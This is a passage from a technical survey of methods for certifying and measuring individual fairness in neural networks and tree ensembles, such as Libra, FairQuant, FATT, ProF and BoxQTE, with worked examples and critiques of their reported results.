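where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 2.5, p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, the radius is about 5.8. The image gets a certificate if the radius is larger than d.

The bounds come from samples, so an unlucky sample can produce a false certificate. The settings in the experiments limit this risk to 1.1% per image. Peychev and colleagues looked for false certificates by classifying the two ends of each segment. They checked 150 combinations of model, task, attribute and random seed, with 312 images in each, and found one contradiction in each of eight combinations, which is well within the limit. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which must sample noise for each prediction.

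For recognising smiles in celebrity photographs, with skin tone as the sensitive attribute, the certified share rose from 0.6% with ordinary training to 98.0%, while accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.9%. When skin tone, age and blond hair could all vary, the certified share rose from zero to 86.5%. The low baseline for skin tone is weak evidence of actual unfairness, because the ordinary model gave both end points the same label as the original image in 78.4% of cases. Its true share could therefore be anywhere from about 0.6% to 78.4%.

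The choice of direction also makes a big difference. Peychev and colleagues computed the "pale skin" direction using several published methods, and ordinary models scored 0.6%, 34.0% or 89.0% depending on the method. Someone has to look at the decoded faces to judge whether a given segment changes only skin tone, and whether it misses faces that a human would consider similar. No certificate turned out to be wrong for artificial images of coloured shapes, where the true similar images are available, but certificates for real photographs can't be checked this way.

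### Finding where a sensitive attribute matters

The methods so far start from one person. If similar inputs may differ only in a sensitive attribute, a network can be fair to everyone without giving everyone the same prediction. It therefore also makes sense to analyse whole regions of the input space and find where the attribute changes the prediction.

*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) presents Libra, a tool that gives exact fairness certification wherever it has enough time. Working backwards from each output to the inputs that produce it would mean going through every combination of ReLU cases, so Libra first runs a quick forward analysis, for instance with boxes, to reduce the number of combinations. Two settings control the effort. U is the largest number of undecided ReLUs allowed in the backward analysis, and L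 is the smallest width to which Libra will cut a region.

An example network with four hidden neurons approves or denies credit based on the amount requested and the applicant's age, both scaled from 0 to 1. Age is the sensitive attribute, U is 2 and L is 0.25.

1. Over the whole input space, all four ReLUs are undecided. This is more than two, so Libra halves the range of the amount. It never cuts along age, because each region has to contain applicants of every age.
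2. For amounts up to 0.5, three ReLUs are always active, so the region is ready for the backward analysis.
3. Libra cuts the upper half again. Between 0.5 and 0.75, two ReLUs are always active, which is enough. Above 0.75 too many remain undecided, and the region has already reached the minimum width, so Libra leaves it out.
4. The backward analysis computes the exact set of inputs that lead to approval and the exact set that lead to denial. Libra then removes age from both descriptions. If an amount appears in both, age can change the decision for that amount.

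The network is fair for amounts up to 0.5. Age affects its predictions for amounts between 0.54 and 0.75, which make up 21% of the input space. The analysis excluded a quarter of the input space, and whether the network is fair there is unknown. Regions don't depend on each other, so many processors can analyze them at the same time.

To test Libra, Urban and colleagues built one version of the German data in which age never affects the label, and a second in which they gave bad ratings to some people aged 60 and over who had asked for more than €1,000. They trained eight networks on each. For requests above €1,000, Libra found that age changed the outcome in a median of 23.4% of the input space for networks trained on the biased data, and about 6.7% for those trained on the first version. So data without age discrimination still produced networks that used age, presumably because the data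 cover so little of the input space.

Exact analysis takes a lot of computation. The table gives the largest share of the input space that Urban and colleagues could analyse for networks trained on Adult, with 12 processor cores and a 13-hour limit. The share includes regions where Libra found discrimination.

| Hidden neurons | Layers × neurons per layer | Share analysed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
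| 10 | 2 × 5 | 100% | 56 min |
| 12 | 4 × 3 | 99.1% | 1 h 14 min |
| 20 | 4 × 5 | 89.3% | over 13 h |
| 40 | 4 × 10 | 37.2% | 11 h 32 min |
| 45 | 9 × 5 | 49.6% | 3 h 23 min |

Libra can analyze larger networks if the query is limited to a small part of the input space. For a network with 1,280 hidden neurons, it covered 99.9% of the inputs for single white blue-collar workers in the private sector aged up to 53, a group that makes up 0.009% of the input space, in about seven minutes. For all white people in the same age range, it covered 83.3% in just over seven hours. In both cases, all of the coverage came from the forward analysis, so the network gives every input in a certified region the same prediction.

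### Faster answers for larger regions

*FairQuant* drops the backward analysis and relies on splitting regions. For each region, its tool runs an affine analysis twice, once for each of the sensitive attribute's two values. If both score intervals lie on the same side of the cut-off, the tool certifies the region. If they lie on opposite sides, it falsifies the region, meaning that the attribute changes the outcome for everyone in it. Otherwise, it halves the region along the input that seems to affect the score most.

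For the hiring network, the first run gives score intervals of [−0.2, 2.64] for women and about [−0.8, 2.37] for men. Both contain zero, so the run certifies nothing. The tool then splits the inputs by interview score. For interview scores of 4 and 5, both intervals are positive, which certifies 12 of the 30 combinations of interview score and experience, or 40%. A further split certifies the six combinations with an interview score of 3. Checking the remaining 12 by hand shows that the network treats men and women differently in six of them, so the true share of fair combinations is 80%.

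The tool halves a region at most 20 times. From the 15th halving on, it also tests up to ten random points in each undecided region, and gives up on the region if it finds a counterexample. These are the results for 32 networks, on an ordinary computer with two processors. Bank is a dataset for predicting whether a bank's customers will respond to its marketing.

| Dataset (attribute) | Inputs | Networks | Hidden neurons | Certified | Falsified | Undecided | Time |
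|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank (age) | 16 | 8 | 18 to 300 | 83.7–96.4% | 0% | 3.6–16.3% | 0.4 to 71 s |
| German (age) | 20 | 5 | 9 to 124 | 32.7–99.8% | 0% | 0.2–67.3% | 0.3 to 32 s |
| Adult (gender) | 13 | 12 | 10 to 200 | 19.1–91.1% | 0% | 8.9–80.9% | 0.9 s to 8 min |
| Compas (race) | 6 | 7 | 24 to 10,000 | 97.3–98.2% | 1.8–2.7% | 0% | 0.01 to 101 s |

FairQuant is a big improvement on Fairify, which passes the network to a logical constraint solver. Fairify usually ran for about half an hour and certified less than 1% of the input space for every Adult network. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025), which proposes training networks that are fair from the start, notes that Fairify's original evaluation verified none of its 25 networks. It found violations in 19 and left six undecided. FairQuant found counterexamples for all 25, and for the seven additional networks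 trained on Compas.

A region counts as falsified only if the attribute affects the prediction for everyone in it, so the "falsified" column can show zero even when the tool finds many counterexamples. For one Adult network, it found 71,012 counterexamples but falsified 0% of the input space. A region with a single known counterexample stays in the undecided 80.9%.

Certification has a similar limitation. FairQuant can never certify a region as a whole if some people in it are accepted and others refused, even if the network ignores gender completely, because the score intervals extend to both sides of the cut-off. Libra's backward analysis can certify such a region. FairQuant has to split it until only thin regions along the decision boundary remain, and the limit of 20 halvings is too low for that. Adult has 12 inputs besides gender here, so each is halved fewer than two times on average,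 and a typical final region still spans more than a quarter of each input's range. Raising the limit would lower the undecided shares but take more time.

High certified shares need the usual check against accuracy. The two German networks with over 99% certified have accuracies of 70.7% and 69.3%, about the same as a network that labels every borrower a good risk.

The result for the network with 10,000 neurons is less impressive than the network's size suggests. Each falsified share on Compas equals the number of counterexamples divided by 625, so the input space seems to contain only 625 combinations of the features other than race. Running the network 1,250 times, once for each combination with each value of race, would have given the same answer without abstract interpretation.

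## Training a classifier so that more individuals can be certified

Verification doesn't make a classifier fairer. The ordinary random forests were certified for only 46.7% of cases on average under the combined relation. To certify more cases without shrinking the relation, an analyst has to train a different classifier, as Ruoss and colleagues did with their encoders for neural networks. For decision trees, Ranzato and colleagues developed FATT (Fairness-Aware Tree Training), which runs the verifier Silva during training.

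### Breeding trees

The usual algorithm builds a decision tree one split at a time. At each node it tries every feature and threshold, and keeps the split that best separates the labels. Fairness can't be judged one split at a time, because part of a tree can be stable when the whole tree is not. Ranzato and Zanella (2020) give an example in *Genetic Adversarial Training of Decision Trees*. The first node of a tree sends everyone with x₁ ≤ 0 to a leaf with label a. A second node gives the rest label b if x₂ ≤ 0, and a otherwise. In the region with x₁ from −1 to 1 and x₂ from −1 to 0, the second node on its own gives every point label b, but the whole tree gives label a to the half where x₁ ≤ 0.

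FATT therefore judges complete trees. It keeps a population of 32 and gives each tree t the score

$$\varphi(t) = 0.9 \cdot \text{acc}(t) + 0.1 \cdot \text{fair}(t),$$

where acc is the accuracy on the training data and fair is the share of training examples for which Silva proves individual fairness. The underlying genetic algorithm, which Ranzato and Zanella designed for robustness, usually starts from trees with a single leaf. It produces each new generation as follows:

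1. Copy the best tree unchanged.
2. Draw two parents at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores.
3. Cut a subtree out of the first parent and put a subtree of the second in its place (crossover). Work out which training examples now reach each node, and prune the nodes that none reach.
4. With some probability, mutate the result by splitting a leaf or collapsing a subtree.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 32 trees again.

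FATT ran for 10 generations on Crime and German and for 100 on the other datasets. Step 1 ensures that the best score never falls, but the search may still miss much better trees.

This approach needs a fast verifier. Training on Adult with 32 trees, 100 generations and 30,162 examples requires about 97 million analyses. Silva analyzes a finished FATT tree in 0.02 milliseconds, and at that speed they take about half an hour. It needs two seconds per analysis for the ordinary forest on Crime, a much smaller dataset, where even ten generations at that speed would take 12 days. Ranzato and colleagues trained single trees and found no significant benefit from combining them into forests.

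### Is it the objective or the size?

Ranzato and colleagues compared FATT with random forests, ordinary trees, and ordinary trees "with hints", whose maximum depth and minimum number of examples per leaf match those of the best FATT trees. The FATT figures are medians of 1,000 training runs, and the certified scores are for the combined relation on the test sets.

| Average over five datasets | Accuracy | Certified | Leaves |
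|---|---|---|---|
| FATT tree | 74.9% | 90.6% | 43 |
| Random forest | 78.4% | 46.7% | about 545,000 |
| Ordinary tree | 77.7% | 52.3% | 572 |
| Ordinary tree with hints | 76.8% | 70.0% | 43 |

The hints alone give almost half of FATT's gain over ordinary trees, although the algorithm that grows the hinted trees ignores fairness. A small tree has fewer thresholds that can separate similar people, so part of FATT's gain could come from growing small trees. The individual datasets help to distinguish this effect from that of training for fairness.

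| Dataset | FATT: accuracy | FATT: certified | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: certified | Hints: accuracy | Hints: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80.8% | 95.2% | 85.3% | 77.6% | 84.8% | 87.5% |
| Compas | 64.1% | 86.0% | 65.9% | 22.3% | 65.9% | 22.3% |
| Crime | 79.5% | 75.2% | 77.7% | 24.3% | 77.4% | 60.7% |
| German | 72.0% | 99.5% | 75.5% | 57.5% | 73.5% | 86.0% |
| Health | 77.9% | 97.0% | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.3% | 93.6% |

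On Compas, tree size does not explain FATT's higher certified score. The ordinary tree has 56 leaves, fewer than the FATT tree's 75, so the hints did not change it. FATT's certified score is still almost four times as high, and its accuracy is only 1.8 points lower. On Crime, FATT beats both kinds of ordinary tree on accuracy and fairness.

The results on Adult and Health are less favourable to FATT. Its objective, φ, gives one point of accuracy the same weight as nine points of fairness, and ordinary trees have higher test-set values of φ on both datasets, with 84.5 against 82.3 on Adult and 83.5 against 79.8 on Health. FATT maximises φ on the training data, where a large ordinary tree is usually even more accurate than on the test data, so the search probably stopped well short of the best tree. The genetic algorithm could include ordinary trees in its first generation, and Step 1 would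 then guarantee a training score at least as high as theirs. Someone who prefers the fairer trees that FATT found should give fairness more weight in φ rather than rely on an incomplete search.

The results also vary between runs, most of all on Compas, where the worst of the 1,000 trees scored only about ten points above the random forest's 30.9%, so it makes sense to train several trees and choose between them on validation data.

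### The constant classifier

A tree with a single leaf is a constant classifier, so it gets the full ten points for fairness in φ. To be worthwhile, a first split must raise accuracy by at least a ninth of the amount by which it lowers fairness. When one label is much more common than the other, always predicting the common label is already accurate, so a split can add little accuracy.

Training for certification can produce a tree that is barely better than a constant classifier, as happens on the German dataset. The median FATT tree there has two leaves, so it checks one condition for each borrower. Its accuracy is 72.0%, compared with 71.0% for labelling everyone a good risk, a difference of two people out of 200. Its balanced accuracy is 52.5%, compared with 50% for a constant classifier. A tree with these figures recognises only about four of the 58 bad risks in the test set. Although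 its certified score of 99.5% is correct, the tree would be of little use to a bank.

Ranzato and colleagues report that FATT trees are on average 3.6 points less accurate than random forests. Balanced accuracy falls further, by 6.6 points, from 72.9% to 66.3%, although they describe it as reflecting the drop in accuracy. The fall in balanced accuracy is small on Compas (2.4 points) and Crime (1.6), where both labels are about equally common, but it is 8.4 points on Adult, 9.7 on Health and 11.1 on German. On Adult, accuracy and balanced accuracy together imply that the FATT tree identifies about a quarter of the people who earn over $50,000, while the forest identifies 46%.

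Replacing accuracy with balanced accuracy in the objective would be easy, because the genetic algorithm only needs to compute each tree's score. A constant classifier on the German dataset would then score 55 instead of 73.9, so trees with splits could outscore it much more easily.

### Trees that ignore the sensitive attribute

FATT's scores for the categorical relation are 100% on four datasets and 99.99% on Health. Its noise and combined scores match to two decimal places on those four datasets and differ by 0.01 points on Health. One would expect these scores if the trees rarely tested the sensitive attribute. If a tree never tests gender, for example, letting gender vary along with the numerical noise makes no more leaves reachable.

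Deleting the attribute from the data before training also guarantees a score of 100% under the categorical relation, and requires no verifier. Ranzato and colleagues don't include this baseline. A random forest trained without the attribute would have equal noise and combined scores. If its noise score stayed at the average of 58.5%, deleting the attribute would account for about 12 of the 44 points that separate the forests from FATT under the combined relation. The other 32 would come from resistance to numerical noise, which is FATT's more substantial achievement.

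Proxies for the attribute can still affect predictions after the attribute is deleted or a tree has learned to ignore it. For this reason, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) considers deletion, known as "fairness through unawareness", generally insufficient, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls it ineffective.

### Keeping a neural network fair from the start

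Crossover suits trees because a subtree still works when it is moved to another tree. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to their weights. Zhang and Sun propose starting with a network that is provably fair and making only changes that preserve fairness. They treat two inputs as similar if they differ at most in the sensitive attribute, and they want fairness over the entire input space.

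The first part is easy. They set the weights to tiny random values and pass the network to Fairify, the constraint-based verifier. Fairify proved all six initial networks fair, taking between 2.3 and 38.1 minutes, although it had verified no trained network in its original evaluation. The initial networks are probably constant classifiers again, giving every input the same prediction. Their accuracies of 75.4% on Adult, 55.6% on Compas and 68.0% on Health are exactly the shares of the more common label in the test sets that Ranzato and colleagues used.

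For the second part, Zhang and Sun randomise the sensitive attribute during training. Whenever the algorithm uses a training example, it keeps the true value of the attribute with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{\gamma}}{e^{\gamma} + k - 1},$$

where k is the number of possible values, and otherwise picks one of the other values at random. With two values and γ = 0, p is ½ and the attribute becomes a coin toss. The algorithm then computes the gradient and updates the weights as usual. An update preserves fairness, they argue, if each weight's gradients are either identical for all values of the attribute or add up to zero over those values. They solve for a γ that makes the relevant gradients cancel on average.

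#### Expected or guaranteed?

Cancelling on average is weaker than cancelling at every step. In their main theorem, Zhang and Sun conclude only that the updated network is "expected" to be fair, and their proof relies on an approximation that holds for small updates. In the next proposition, they say fairness is guaranteed, without further argument.

A one-neuron classifier illustrates the difference. Let the score be w · x + v · s, where s is −1 or +1 depending on the applicant's gender. At first v is 0, so the classifier is fair. With γ = 0, each of the 64 examples in a training batch pushes v up or down at random. If the pushes are equally strong, they cancel exactly in only about one batch in ten. After any other batch, v is slightly above or below zero, so gender changes the decision for applicants close enough to the cut-off. Averaging over more random draws reduces the error, and Zhang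 and Sun bound the probability of a large error, but proving fairness for every possible input requires v to be exactly zero.

They tested the trained networks by changing the sensitive attribute of every person in the test set, for nine combinations of dataset and attribute. No labels changed, whereas ordinary networks kept the same label for between 25.6% and 96.8% of people. The method evidently removes nearly all of the attribute's influence, but certifying the whole input space would still require running a verifier on the final network.

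Average accuracy over the nine combinations is 80.2%, compared with 80.8% for ordinary training. Most of the loss comes from Compas, where accuracy falls from 72.5% to 67.8%. Zhang and Sun don't report balanced accuracy. Training on Adult takes 122 seconds, 2% longer than ordinary training and about a quarter as long as Ruoss and colleagues' method. That excludes the 38 minutes that Fairify spent on the initial network, though several training runs could share that step.

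A network that never receives the sensitive attribute satisfies the same definition exactly, for every input and however long it is trained. Zhang and Sun don't compare their method with this option either, so it is unclear what the randomisation adds.

### Repairing an unfair network

Sometimes retraining a network is impractical, for instance because another company trained it on private data. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents ProF, a method that modifies an existing network until it is provably fair to a chosen list of people. In the experiments, the list has 100 people from the training data, and ProF also uses 100 to 500 labelled examples to preserve accuracy.

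ProF first works on all layers except the last. For each person on the list, it propagates the similar set through these layers to get a box that contains all the results. It then runs 200 steps of gradient descent to shrink the boxes while keeping predictions accurate. This resembles Ruoss and colleagues' encoder training, but the boxes are sound, so they always contain the worst case.

Narrower boxes alone don't guarantee equal labels, so in a second step ProF looks for the smallest change to the last layer's weights and bias that makes the scores in each listed person's similar set either all at least zero or all below zero. A binary variable per person selects the label, and a mixed-integer linear programming solver finds the solution.

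Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a small network:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + 6x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 - 6x_2), \quad y = 1 - 0.1h_1 - 0.1h_2.$$

In the set of similar inputs, the sensitive attribute x₁ ranges from 0 to 8 and x₂ ranges from −1 to 1. The score y is 0.2 at (4, 0) but −0.6 at (8, 1), so the network is unfair. Interval arithmetic puts h₁ and h₂ each between 0 and 14. To keep y nonnegative when both are 14, the solver has to raise each weight from −0.1 to about −0.036. But h₁ and h₂ can't both be 14, since one requires x₂ = 1 and the other x₂ = −1. Their sum never exceeds 16, so weights of −0.0625 would be enough.

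This is the dependency problem, and here it makes the repair larger than necessary. ProF reduces the error by bounding h₁ and h₂ with linear expressions in x₁ and x₂, as an affine analysis does. In the example, these bounds limit the sum to 19.6, so weights of about −0.051 suffice. The linear bounds make the optimisation problem harder, because the unknown weights multiply the unknown values of h₁ and h₂. For fixed weights, finding the lowest score is a linear program. ProF replaces this program with its dual, an equivalent maximisation problem in which these products do not appear.

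#### What the repair covers

Every solution gives a network that is fair on the entire similar set of each listed person. A solution always exists, because setting all the last layer's weights to zero makes the network's output constant. Only the preference for small changes keeps the second step from producing such a network.

Ma and colleagues repaired networks for nine combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, so that changing only that attribute would not change a listed person's label. The repair reduced the share of listed people treated unfairly from 9.2% on average to zero. The guarantee covers only those people, but the improvement mostly carries over to others. The share of people whose label depends on the attribute fell from 10.6% to 0.43% in the full datasets, and from 4.8% to 0.33% among 100,000 random inputs. The worst remaining case is race on Adult, where the repaired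 network is unfair to 1.48% of the dataset, or roughly 720 people.

The repair takes 18 seconds on average and lowers accuracy by 2.3 points. Both repaired German networks have an accuracy of 69.67%, down from 72.67%, and show no unfairness on the dataset or the random inputs. About 70% of the borrowers in the dataset are good risks, so these networks may label everyone a good risk. Ma and colleagues don't report balanced accuracy, which would show whether the networks do this.

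A much simpler repair for these nine cases is to give the network the same value of the sensitive attribute for everyone. The output then can't depend on the true value. The only predictions that can change are those of people whose label depended on the attribute. For gender on Adult, this was 2.7% of the dataset, so accuracy can fall by at most about 2.7 points, which is also how much ProF's repair lowered it. On German, the limit is 2.6 points, and ProF's repair lowered accuracy by 3.0. The limit is much higher for age on Compas, where the labels of 44.9% of defendants depended on the attribute.

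Fixing the attribute's value doesn't help with numerical tolerances, because a lender can't give every applicant the same income. ProF can handle changes to the sensitive attribute and a numerical feature together. Ma and colleagues tested this in six further experiments with small numerical changes, such as one working hour per week on Adult. The repaired networks were again fair to all 100 listed people, and the estimated share of the full datasets treated unfairly fell from 6.7% to 0.5%. An applicant who isn't on the list still needs a separate certificate. If the analysis finds a counterexample, the lender can add that applicant to the list and repeat the repair, but this produces a new network, so the lender has to recompute every certificate for people outside the list.

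## What a certified score covers, and how to reach the whole input space

Suppose a sound analysis certifies 181 of the 200 borrowers in the German test set under the noise relation. This proves that, for each of those 181 borrowers, the classifier gives every similar person the same label.

A certificate for one person also certifies some neighbours at a smaller tolerance. If everyone within 0.3 of Ann gets her label, and Bob is within 0.1 of Ann, then everyone within 0.2 of Bob is within 0.3 of Ann. Bob is therefore certified at a tolerance of 0.2 without further analysis.

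For everybody else, the score is a statistical estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. If the 200 borrowers are a random sample of future applicants, the standard error of the certified share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.905 \cdot 0.095}{200}} \approx 0.021.$$

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 86.4% to 94.6%. Wilson's interval, which is more accurate for shares close to 100%, runs from 85.6% to 93.8%. With the 15,060 people in the Adult test set, the same score would have a margin of about half a percentage point. Even a perfect score on German would leave some doubt, because if the analysis failed for 1.5% of all applicants, a random sample of 200 would still contain no failures about 5% of the time.

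These intervals are valid only if nobody used the test set to choose the classifier. A developer who trains 1,000 trees and keeps the one with the best test score will report a score that is too high. The average also doesn't show whether the failures are concentrated in one group. If all 19 failures are among the 30 oldest borrowers, most of that group has no certificate.

### Conditions that cover everyone who meets them

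In *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2022) call local fairness "a rather weak property" because it concerns only specific test cases. They add that representative test data may be hard to collect for minorities, for whom fairness matters particularly. For tree ensembles, they instead generate a list of readable conditions, each of which guarantees fairness to every possible person who meets it. They count two people as similar if they differ only in sensitive features, so a useful classifier can satisfy the property on every input.

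The method works as follows:

1. A verifier examines the trees without reference to any dataset. It returns a set of boxes that contain every input whose label could change with the sensitive features. The boxes may also contain inputs that the classifier treats fairly.
2. The algorithm collects single comparisons, such as "income above 5", that put an input outside at least one box. It accepts a comparison if it rules out all the boxes.
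3. It combines the remaining comparisons into pairs, then triples and so on, and accepts each combination that avoids every box.

Suppose one box has x₁ in (1, 5] and x₂ in (3, 8], and a second has x₁ in (4, 7] and x₂ in (2, 6]. The comparisons x₁ ≤ 1, x₁ > 7, x₂ ≤ 2 and x₂ > 8 each exclude both boxes. The comparison x₁ > 5 excludes only the first box and x₂ > 6 only the second, but together they exclude both. The combination of x₁ > 5 and x₂ ≤ 3 still overlaps the second box, so the algorithm has to refine it.

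An analyst can stop the algorithm after any round, and the conditions found so far will be correct. For one forest trained on the German dataset, the condition that covers the most training cases describes borrowers who have no checking account, have savings on record and have no other instalment plans. The forest's prediction for these borrowers never depends on their recorded sex.

Calzavara and colleagues tested random forests of up to 13 trees with a maximum depth of six, using sex as the sensitive feature. The table shows the share of cases inside the boxes for the largest forests. This share is an upper bound on the share treated unfairly.

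| Dataset | Test set | 100,000 random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.6% | 23.5% |
| German | 37.5% | 48.6% |
| Health | 2.0% | 25.9% |

Short conditions cover most of the cases outside the boxes. On Adult, conditions with at most four comparisons cover over 90% of these cases. On Health, two comparisons are enough to cover nearly all of them, while on German it takes five to cover about 80%. Six rounds of the search took about 30 minutes on Adult, five minutes on German and 13 seconds on Health, but the time grows exponentially with the number of rounds and the size of the forest.

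The objection to local fairness is right about a published score, because the next applicant can't conclude anything definite from it. The objection is weaker against local certification itself, because a lender can run the verifier on each new applicant before deciding. The conditions also let a person without access to the model check whether they meet one, and let a regulator see before deployment which groups lack a guarantee. But how much of the input space the conditions cover depends on the verifier in the first step. If its boxes are too large, further rounds won't recover the fair cases inside them.

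### Exempting decisions the classifier is unsure about

With a numerical tolerance, chains of similar people rule out global fairness for any classifier that makes real use of its numerical features. Athavale and colleagues therefore require equal labels only where the classifier is confident. A neural network usually converts its scores into probabilities, and its confidence in a prediction is the largest of these. For a threshold κ, the requirement is

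$$\forall x, x':\ (x, x') \in S \,\wedge\, \text{conf}(x) > \kappa \ \Rightarrow\ C(x) = C(x').$$

Suppose the toy lender, whose score is s = 2 · income − debt, estimates the probability of repayment as 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If similar people's incomes and debts can each differ by up to 0.3, their scores differ by at most 0.9. A score of 0.9 gives an estimated probability of 0.711. When the lender's confidence in either label is higher than that, the applicant's score is more than 0.9 from the cut-off, so every similar person gets the same label. The lender is therefore fair to everyone in this sense for κ = 0.72.

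A weakness of the threshold κ is that it depends on the scale of the scores. If the lender multiplies every score by 10 before computing probabilities, no decision changes, but the required κ rises to 0.9999. Dividing by 10 instead lowers it to 0.53. A low threshold is therefore impressive only if the probabilities are well calibrated, so that about 80% of applicants with an estimate of 0.8 actually repay. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network with low confidence everywhere passes trivially, and they leave calibration to other research.

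Marabou, a constraint solver for neural networks, verifies the property by searching for a pair that violates it. Marabou can't handle the exponential function used to compute the probabilities, so 35 straight segments approximate that function. The approximation is almost exact with two labels, but with three it can misstate the confidence by about 0.17.

In the experiments, which used networks of up to 50 neurons, the German network passed for numerical changes at thresholds above 0.75 and failed below 0.7. The Compas network passed for changes of ethnicity only at 0.999, after nearly three hours of computation. One counterexample had a true confidence of 0.969, so exempting uncertain cases would still leave violations at high confidence. Changes of gender produced counterexamples at every threshold.

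The Adult network passed for numerical changes at every confidence above 0.5. With two labels, this covers every input except exact ties. By the chain argument, the network must then give the same label to everybody with the same categorical features. Its accuracy is 77%, close to the 75.4% a constant classifier gets on the Adult test set used earlier.

### Measuring how much of the input space is unfair

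Another way to relax the global property is to allow violations and measure their extent. Suppose a lender approves applicants over 40 and denies the rest, ages run from 0 to 100, and the tolerance is four years. The lender is unfair to applicants between 36 and 44. Those ages make up 8% of the range, so the lender is fair on the other 92%.

*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* presents BoxQTE, a tool that performs this calculation with many features. It works with the boxes that correspond to combinations of leaves. For two such boxes A and B with different labels, BoxQTE extends B by the tolerance in each non-sensitive feature and ignores its limits on the sensitive ones. The part of A inside the extended B consists of inputs with a counterexample in B. If B allows only one value of the sensitive attribute, BoxQTE also removes the people in A who have that value, because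 this version of fairness compares only people whose sensitive attributes differ. A constraint solver finds the pairs of boxes where such a part exists, and BoxQTE adds up the volume of these parts without counting any overlap twice.

The calculation can stop early and still give a valid range. If BoxQTE has checked boxes with a total volume c, and found a volume u of unfair inputs in them, then in a space of total volume V

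$$\frac{c - u}{V} \ \le\ \text{fair share}\ \le\ \frac{V - u}{V}.$$

For instance, after checking 60% of the space and finding 5% of the total unfair, it can report a fair share between 55% and 95%. It checks large boxes first because they narrow the range fastest. The same method can be applied to only the inputs above a confidence threshold.

The experiments used boosted ensembles of 50 trees with a maximum depth of three. BoxQTE found the exact share in all 25 test cases within the ten-minute limit, taking 131 seconds on average. Three versions of a competing method, which adapts FairQuant's repeated splitting of regions to trees, each finished between five and nine cases. None finished any of the 15 cases that used a numerical tolerance.

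When only the sensitive attribute could change, the fair share was 91.8% for age on Bank, 97.8% for gender on German and 98.5% for gender on Compas. For gender on Adult it was 100%, and the calculation took less than a tenth of a second, probably because no tree tested gender. The number of boxes usually grows exponentially with the size of the ensemble, so these times are a poor guide to how long the calculation would take for ensembles with hundreds of deep trees.

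#### Counting regions

In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) count regions instead of measuring volume. The thresholds in the trees cut each feature's range into intervals, and a region is one combination of intervals. A region is sensitive if the score changes by more than a chosen gap G when the sensitive features cross at most d thresholds and the other features stay the same.

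Their small example has two features with two thresholds each, which gives 3 · 3 = 9 regions. With d = 1 and G = 80, two neighbouring regions are sensitive, with scores of −15 and 70. The gap is between scores, not labels, so a change from 50 to 140 would also count, but a change from −30 to 30 would not, even if it reversed a decision.

The XCount tool considers each permitted change of the sensitive features separately. It removes the branches that the change makes unreachable and encodes the resulting difference in scores as a decision diagram, a compact graph in which solutions are easy to count. The same region can be sensitive to several changes, so adding up the counts would count some regions more than once. XCount instead keeps a random sample of sensitive regions and removes duplicates as it goes. Whenever the sample gets too large, XCount discards each region with probability one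 half. It estimates the number of sensitive regions by dividing the final sample size by the probability that a region stays in the sample until the end.

With probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true count. For ε = δ = 0.1, the sample limit is about 6,600 regions, even if billions are sensitive.

XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 test cases within 30 minutes each, compared with 721 for the best alternative, a general-purpose counting program. It solved fewer than half of the cases with more than 400 thresholds. Naik and colleagues also applied it to ensembles trained on Adult with increasing penalties for complexity. Accuracy hardly changed as the penalties increased, but the number of sensitive regions fell, which suggests that some of the sensitivity came from overfitting.

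### Does a share of the input space describe people?

Data from real people occupies a small, unusual part of the input space. In the Adult results of Calzavara and colleagues, the boxes contained 23.5% of random inputs but only 0.6% of the test set. The difference went the other way for the networks of Ma and colleagues before the repair.

Volume also depends on the range the analyst declares for each feature. The lender with a cut-off at 40 is unfair on 8% of a range from 0 to 100, but only 6.7% of a range from 0 to 120. Neither figure measures how many applicants are between 36 and 44.

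Counting regions avoids this problem, but the count depends on the thresholds. If 400 thresholds are spread evenly over ten features, there are 41¹⁰, or about 10¹⁶, regions. The Adult dataset has 45,222 people after cleaning, so nearly all the regions would be empty. An analyst could weight each region by the estimated share of applicants inside it, but the result would be no more accurate than those estimates.

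Volumes and counts are more useful for comparing versions of a model and finding where it discriminates. For age on the German dataset, only 0.04% of the input space is unfair, and the best of four testing tools found 1,930 counterexamples in an hour. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* reports that BoxQTE measured the unfair regions and sampled nearly a million counterexamples from them in a total of 32 seconds.

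Wicker and colleagues (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, focus on inputs that are closer to real people. They seek guarantees for the data distribution and for every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein (earthmover) distance of it.

For example, suppose the classifier is also fair to everyone within 0.5 of each of the 181 certified borrowers. For a numerical tolerance τ, certifying these borrowers at τ + 0.5 is enough to prove this. A shift that moves people by 0.02 on average can move at most 0.02/0.5 = 4% of them by 0.5 or more. The classifier therefore remains fair to at least 86.5% of the shifted population.

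Such a guarantee covers gradual changes, like a general rise in incomes, but not the arrival of a large group unlike anyone in the data. It also doesn't remove the sampling error, because with many features, even the population the 200 borrowers came from is probably further than 0.02 from the sample.

### Checking decisions after deployment

*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) applies the fairness condition to the decisions a classifier has already made. A sequence of decisions passes if no two similar people in it received different outcomes. A globally fair classifier always produces sequences that pass, but an unfair one can too, if no two similar people whom it would treat differently both apply.

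The monitor stores all past decisions. For each new decision, it lists every earlier person who was similar but got a different outcome, so that a human can examine these cases. The main difficulty is finding similar people quickly as the history grows. The simplest method compares the new person with everyone. For long histories, a faster method sorts people into bins as wide as the tolerance and compares the new person only with those in the same or adjacent bins.

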